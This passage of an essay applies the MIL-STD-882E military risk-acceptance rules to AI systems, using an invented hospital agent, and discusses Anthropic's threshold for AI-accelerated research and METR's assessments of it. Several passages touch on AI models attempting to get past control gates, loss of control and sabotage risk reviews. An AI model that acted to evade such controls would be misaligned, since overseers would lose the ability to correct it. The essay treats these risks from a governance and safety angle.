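The case is a poor substitute for concurrence, although a court can refuse, which outside reviewers at most AI companies cannot do. The companies were already using and selling their models when the groups sued, so any refusal would come after the exposure began. California's unfair competition law also requires private plaintiffs to show a loss of money or property, so the groups could lose without the judge considering whether the public accepts the risk. Even if the groups won, other developers could keep using and selling their own models.

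The companies' executives have no better mandate to accept the risk on everyone's behalf than the four plaintiff groups have to refuse it. Nobody elected the groups either, and many people would rather have the technology than stop it, so the companies could fairly object to the groups deciding for everyone.

### The empty field in the log

The invented company can get reasonably good concurrence for the agent hazard, but not for extinction. Its outside signatory, the board's safety committee, might judge the evidence well, but the people exposed didn't choose it. If the company followed the military rule strictly and extended it to the extra severity category, the CEO could not accept the extinction risk, and the successor would stay switched off until some public body had the authority to agree.

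Few companies would accept that while their competitors carried on. Under a weaker version, the company would give the evidence to a government AI institute 60 days before internal use begins and treat any objection as a refusal. An institute that raises no objection may just be short of staff, so silence shouldn't count as agreement. The company should enter "none obtained" in the log's concurrence field, so that anyone who later reads the CEO's signature can see that nobody agreed on behalf of the public.

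## Accepting the risk again when the system changes

An official who accepts a risk under MIL-STD-882E accepts it for one documented version of the system. The Department of Defense requires the program to give the government a record of that version and the documents supporting the decision, and the government keeps them for the life of the system.

An acceptance of event risk also covers only one event, such as a development test, a demonstration or fielding, so one system may need many acceptances. For the hospital agent, a trial at ten hospitals and a general release are two events and need two signatures, even if the software is identical.

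After a system is fielded, a new signature is required if somebody discovers a new hazard or if a known risk turns out to be worse than thought. For known risks, the standard's step on acceptance applies when a risk is "higher or lower than previously recognized", but its step on managing the system in service mentions only a higher risk level. Because High is the top level, a High risk could become much worse without requiring a new signature if only the second wording counted.

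The program office has to watch for changes in the users, interfaces, hardware, software and missions, and for new data on mishaps and the condition of the equipment. Safety staff need to hear about these changes, for example by taking part in configuration control, the process for approving and recording design changes. Engineers should also rate software's control category again when they connect old software to a larger group of systems. For example, an AI agent may be able to cause different mishaps once it starts taking requests from another company's scheduling software, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

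Task 304, which applies only if the government puts it in the contract, covers engineering changes in more detail. The contractor applies the safety procedure to every proposed change, deficiency report, mishap and request for a waiver (permission to depart from a requirement). For each proposed change, engineers look for new hazards, existing hazards it would alter, and ways to use it to reduce a risk. They also review mishaps on similar systems, which for an AI developer would include its competitors' incidents.

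### What changes after an AI system's release

| Change | Example for the agent | Nearest equivalent for an aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Model 4.3 misjudges different databases from model 4.2 | A new engine |
| Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) | A hospital group trains the agent to ask fewer questions | A modification by one customer |
| Tools and permissions | The agent gets an administrator's password | A new weapon |
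| Prompting and surrounding software | A new program lets the agent plan and retry for hours | New tactics or flight software |
| More copies | Tasks rise from 2 million to 20 million a day | A bigger fleet |
| New users | Intensive care wards start using it | Another service starts flying it |
| Newly discovered abilities | Somebody finds that it can recover deleted passwords | None that is close |

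People can discover years later that an AI model has an ability nobody knew about. A gearbox may turn out to be weaker than its designers thought, but it won't turn out to do an unrelated job. In 2022, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google added "Let's think step by step" to the questions they gave an OpenAI model. Its score on one set of arithmetic problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, without any change to the model.

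Better software around a model can have a similar effect. In 2025, a team that included researchers from Sakana AI let a coding agent rewrite its own program while the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed fixed. The agent's score on a test of real programming problems rose from 20% to 50%. Later that year, the start-up Poetiq built a program that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers. Within weeks of the model's release, the program had raised Gemini's score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from about 80 cents to about $30.

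A model that solves puzzles better isn't necessarily more dangerous, and few attackers would pay nearly forty times as much per answer. Still, a company that tests only the bare model on release day may badly underestimate what customers can do with it a few months later.

Safeguards can also turn out to be weaker than the official believed. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. The rating was still no higher than "low". Under 882E, such a finding would call for a new acceptance even though nobody had changed the product.

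### A faster agent

The invented company's CEO has accepted the agent hazard of model 4.2 with gate 1.3 for one year. In that version, every change waits in a queue until the gate has checked it against the hospital's list of clinical systems. Hospitals complain that this is slow. The company plans to let the agent make changes directly and have the gate check them afterwards, and it expects new contracts to raise the number of tasks tenfold.

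| | Accepted version | Direct changes only | Ten times the tasks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised changes attempted a year | 73 | 73 | 730 | 730 |
| Share the gate stops | 95% | None | 95% | None |
| Expected fatal mishaps a year | 0.0365 | 0.73 | 0.365 | 7.3 |
| Code and risk level | 1B, High | 1A, High | 1A, High | 1A, High |
| Software control category | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Software criticality index | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

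Together, the two changes make the risk 200 times worse, returning it to where it was before the company added any safeguards. The risk level and the criticality index stay the same because both were already at their worst values. A company that asked for a new signature only when one of these changed would not ask for one here.

The CEO should sign again because the configuration is new and the risk is higher. Before that, the head of safety must endorse the new estimate and the hospitals' user representative must agree to it. Engineers must also redo the verification, because the proof that no command reaches a listed system without an approval code relied on commands waiting for the gate.

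Even a small trial now needs the CEO. For ten hospitals over three months, the company expects:

7.3 × 10/500 × 3/12 = 0.0365 fatal mishaps

That is as many as the CEO accepted for a whole year at all 500 hospitals. The executive in charge of several products could have approved the same trial of the old version.

For a less severe hazard, the new permission alone could change who must accept the risk. If the worst outcome is Critical, moving from control category 2 to category 1 changes the criticality index from 2 to 1. Any unfinished analysis then makes the risk High instead of Serious.

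The review might also lead to a better design. Hospitals could list the systems that are definitely not clinical. The agent could act immediately on those and need an approval code for everything else. A database that somebody forgot to list would then be protected instead of exposed.

### When to ask for a new signature

The company should decide before release which changes will require a new acceptance. These would be reasonable triggers:

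| Change | Agent hazard | Extinction entry for the successor |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any version outside a range approved in advance | Any new version |
| Tools and permissions | Access to a new kind of system, or the loss of a chance to intervene | Any new access |
| Amount of use | Expected fatal mishaps double | Ten times as many copies, or ten times the computing power per task |
| Users | A new kind of customer | A new group of staff, or the first customer |
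| Evidence | Eight unauthorised changes get past the gate in a year | An attempt to get past the controls, or a clearly higher score on a test of dangerous abilities |
| Forecast | Signed contracts that would double the expected mishaps | A credible forecast that a limit in the acceptance will soon be passed |
| Time | One year | Three months |

A team would need to keep testing the unchanged model with the best prompts and tools available to find previously unknown abilities before users do.

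Anthropic schedules its risk reports mainly by the calendar. Before 2026, its policy also required a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and better methods of using a model. Calendar time was a crude measure of those improvements, but the company had no better one. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework applies again when a significant change, such as major new features or access to fine-tuning, means that earlier reports on the model no longer apply.

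The EU's Code of Practice is closest to the military list. Companies that sign it must update their report on a model if the model's abilities, tools or uses change materially, or after serious incidents. They must finish the update before putting a deliberate change on the market. But each company judges which changes are material. Where the harm can be counted, a numerical threshold, such as a doubling of expected deaths, would leave less room for argument.

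### Releases that nobody can take back

Re-acceptance assumes that the official can refuse. The military can ground an aircraft, and a company can switch off an agent that runs on its own servers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so a later refusal would have no practical effect.

The official therefore has to consider how other people could modify the model, including by removing its safeguards. OpenAI did something like this before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" threshold. The test was sensible, but it couldn't include techniques not yet invented.

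The assessment should also cover a longer period of exposure. Suppose a model has a 5 in 10,000 chance a year of contributing to a death. Over one year, the probability is Remote and the risk is Serious. If people will use the published copies for ten years, the chance is about 5 in 1,000, so the probability is Occasional and the risk is High.

Publishing the model lets outside researchers study it and lets a hospital keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt. An official may reasonably decide that these benefits are worth the risk. But the decision can't be corrected later, so it should go to someone at least one level higher than the matrix indicates.

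### Use inside the company

Developers often use a model internally for some time before deciding whether to release it. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one of the most useful dates to know is when a model becomes available to most of a developer's staff. Outsiders who follow only public launches miss this date, and by launch the model may already be helping to build its successor.

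AI companies may also use their models more intensively than customers do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a loose estimate that these companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users have. If that is even roughly right, tests run with a customer's computing power reveal little about what a model can do for its developer.

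Evaluators have begun to treat internal use as a separate risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some assessments are also tied to particular models, much like a military risk acceptance. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's February risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

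The rule is harder to follow during training because the weights change constantly, and nobody could sign for each of the thousands of versions. The CEO and the outside signatory could accept the successor's risk before training starts, up to a stated level of ability. They would have to sign again if tests during training showed that the model had exceeded that level, and again before staff could use the finished model.

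### Anthropic's threshold in November 2026

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways a company can reach it. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for its models to improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The second condition applies if Anthropic either observes or expects the doubling.

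| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports that AI has accelerated its research, but by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Its stock market prospectus warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes two assessments of the acceleration |
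| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 states that the model isn't considered to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

The filing, which Zinner quotes, bases this conclusion on the progress Anthropic expects from later models and on its general pace, not on anything Anthropic had seen in current models. This is compatible with the system card, which covered a single model.

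METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. It also finds that the public report understated the acceleration. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a factor just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures.

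Describing 1.97 as "less than two" is accurate but misleading when the threshold is two. METR's criticism is narrow, though. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

METR's second assessment covered the period to October. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. The benchmark estimate was 1.9, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about task difficulty. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

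Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Zinner adds that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

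Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models. But in the filing it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. Under a military-style rule, the company would have to identify which hazards had become more likely and who accepted the higher risk. Loss of control would be an obvious candidate, since faster research leaves less time to understand each model before the next one arrives.

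### Whether to sign on the basis of a forecast

Every first acceptance under 882E depends on a forecast, because the official signs before anyone is exposed to the risk. Re-acceptance after fielding usually waits for data. Waiting is reasonable for a part that wears out at a steady rate, but AI research can advance a long way while the data come in. If the pace has doubled and it takes six months to confirm this from benchmark scores, the company will have made progress that would have taken a year at the old pace before anyone signs again.

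Forecasts can be too low or too high. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A company that relied on that forecast alone would have asked for a signature too late. A forecast that is too high could needlessly delay a useful product. Staff who want to launch can also usually find someone whose forecast suits them.

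The best rule is probably to let a forecast bring a signature forward but never postpone one. Anthropic's "observe or expect" test has this form. The company should log each forecast with its date, range and author so that others can later check its accuracy. The official would still have to sign for each model once it exists, because a forecast isn't a configuration that engineers can test.

The company can easily forecast some increases in use. Its sales staff know which hospitals will start using the agent next quarter, so it has no excuse for waiting until the number of tasks has risen tenfold before seeking risk acceptance again.

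### Keeping the signature from becoming routine

The main drawback of re-acceptance is that it may be required far too often. If the company updates its products weekly and has twenty High risks in its log, the CEO would have to sign 1,040 acceptances a year. At twenty minutes each, that is almost nine weeks of full-time work, so in practice the CEO would stop reading them before signing.

Something similar happened at NASA. In 1985, after engineers found damaged seals in the space shuttle's boosters, the agency formally restricted further launches. A manager then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. On the next flight, in January 1986, a seal failed and destroyed Challenger, killing all seven people on board.

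The company can avoid most of these signatures by having the official approve a range of changes in advance. American law has allowed this for medical devices since 2022. A manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make, how it will test them and how they could affect patients. If the Food and Drug Administration approves the plan, changes within it don't need a new application. Similarly, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope.

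For the agent, the CEO might approve any update that leaves the tools, permissions and gate unchanged, keeps the number of tasks below 3 million a day and doesn't raise the rate of unauthorised changes. The last condition is hard to verify. At 2 million tasks a day, the company expects only 1.4 attempts a week. An update that made attempts ten times as frequent would average 14 a week, which would stand out, but one that doubled them would average 2.8, and a week with about that many could easily happen by chance. The company would need to test updates on simulated cases that are much harder than normal work, or accept that it will take longer to notice smaller increases.

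Small changes can also add up. If each weekly update raised the risk by 5%, an increase nobody would notice, the risk would be almost thirteen times as high after a year. The company should therefore compare each update with the version the CEO last signed for, not with last week's version. Somebody outside the product team should confirm that the update is within the range, and the servers should block any update that isn't.

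Each request for a signature should begin with what has changed since the last signature and how much the estimate has moved. The company could also count how often the CEO asks a question or sends a request back. If the CEO has approved 200 requests in a row without asking a question, either the range is too narrow or the CEO is no longer reading the requests.

The successor should have a much narrower range of changes that don't require a new acceptance, because nobody can measure whether an update has made extinction more likely. The range could cover repairs to the software around the model that don't affect the model's access, monitors or abilities. Any other change would go back to the CEO and the outside signatory, so the company would have to update the successor less often than it would like.
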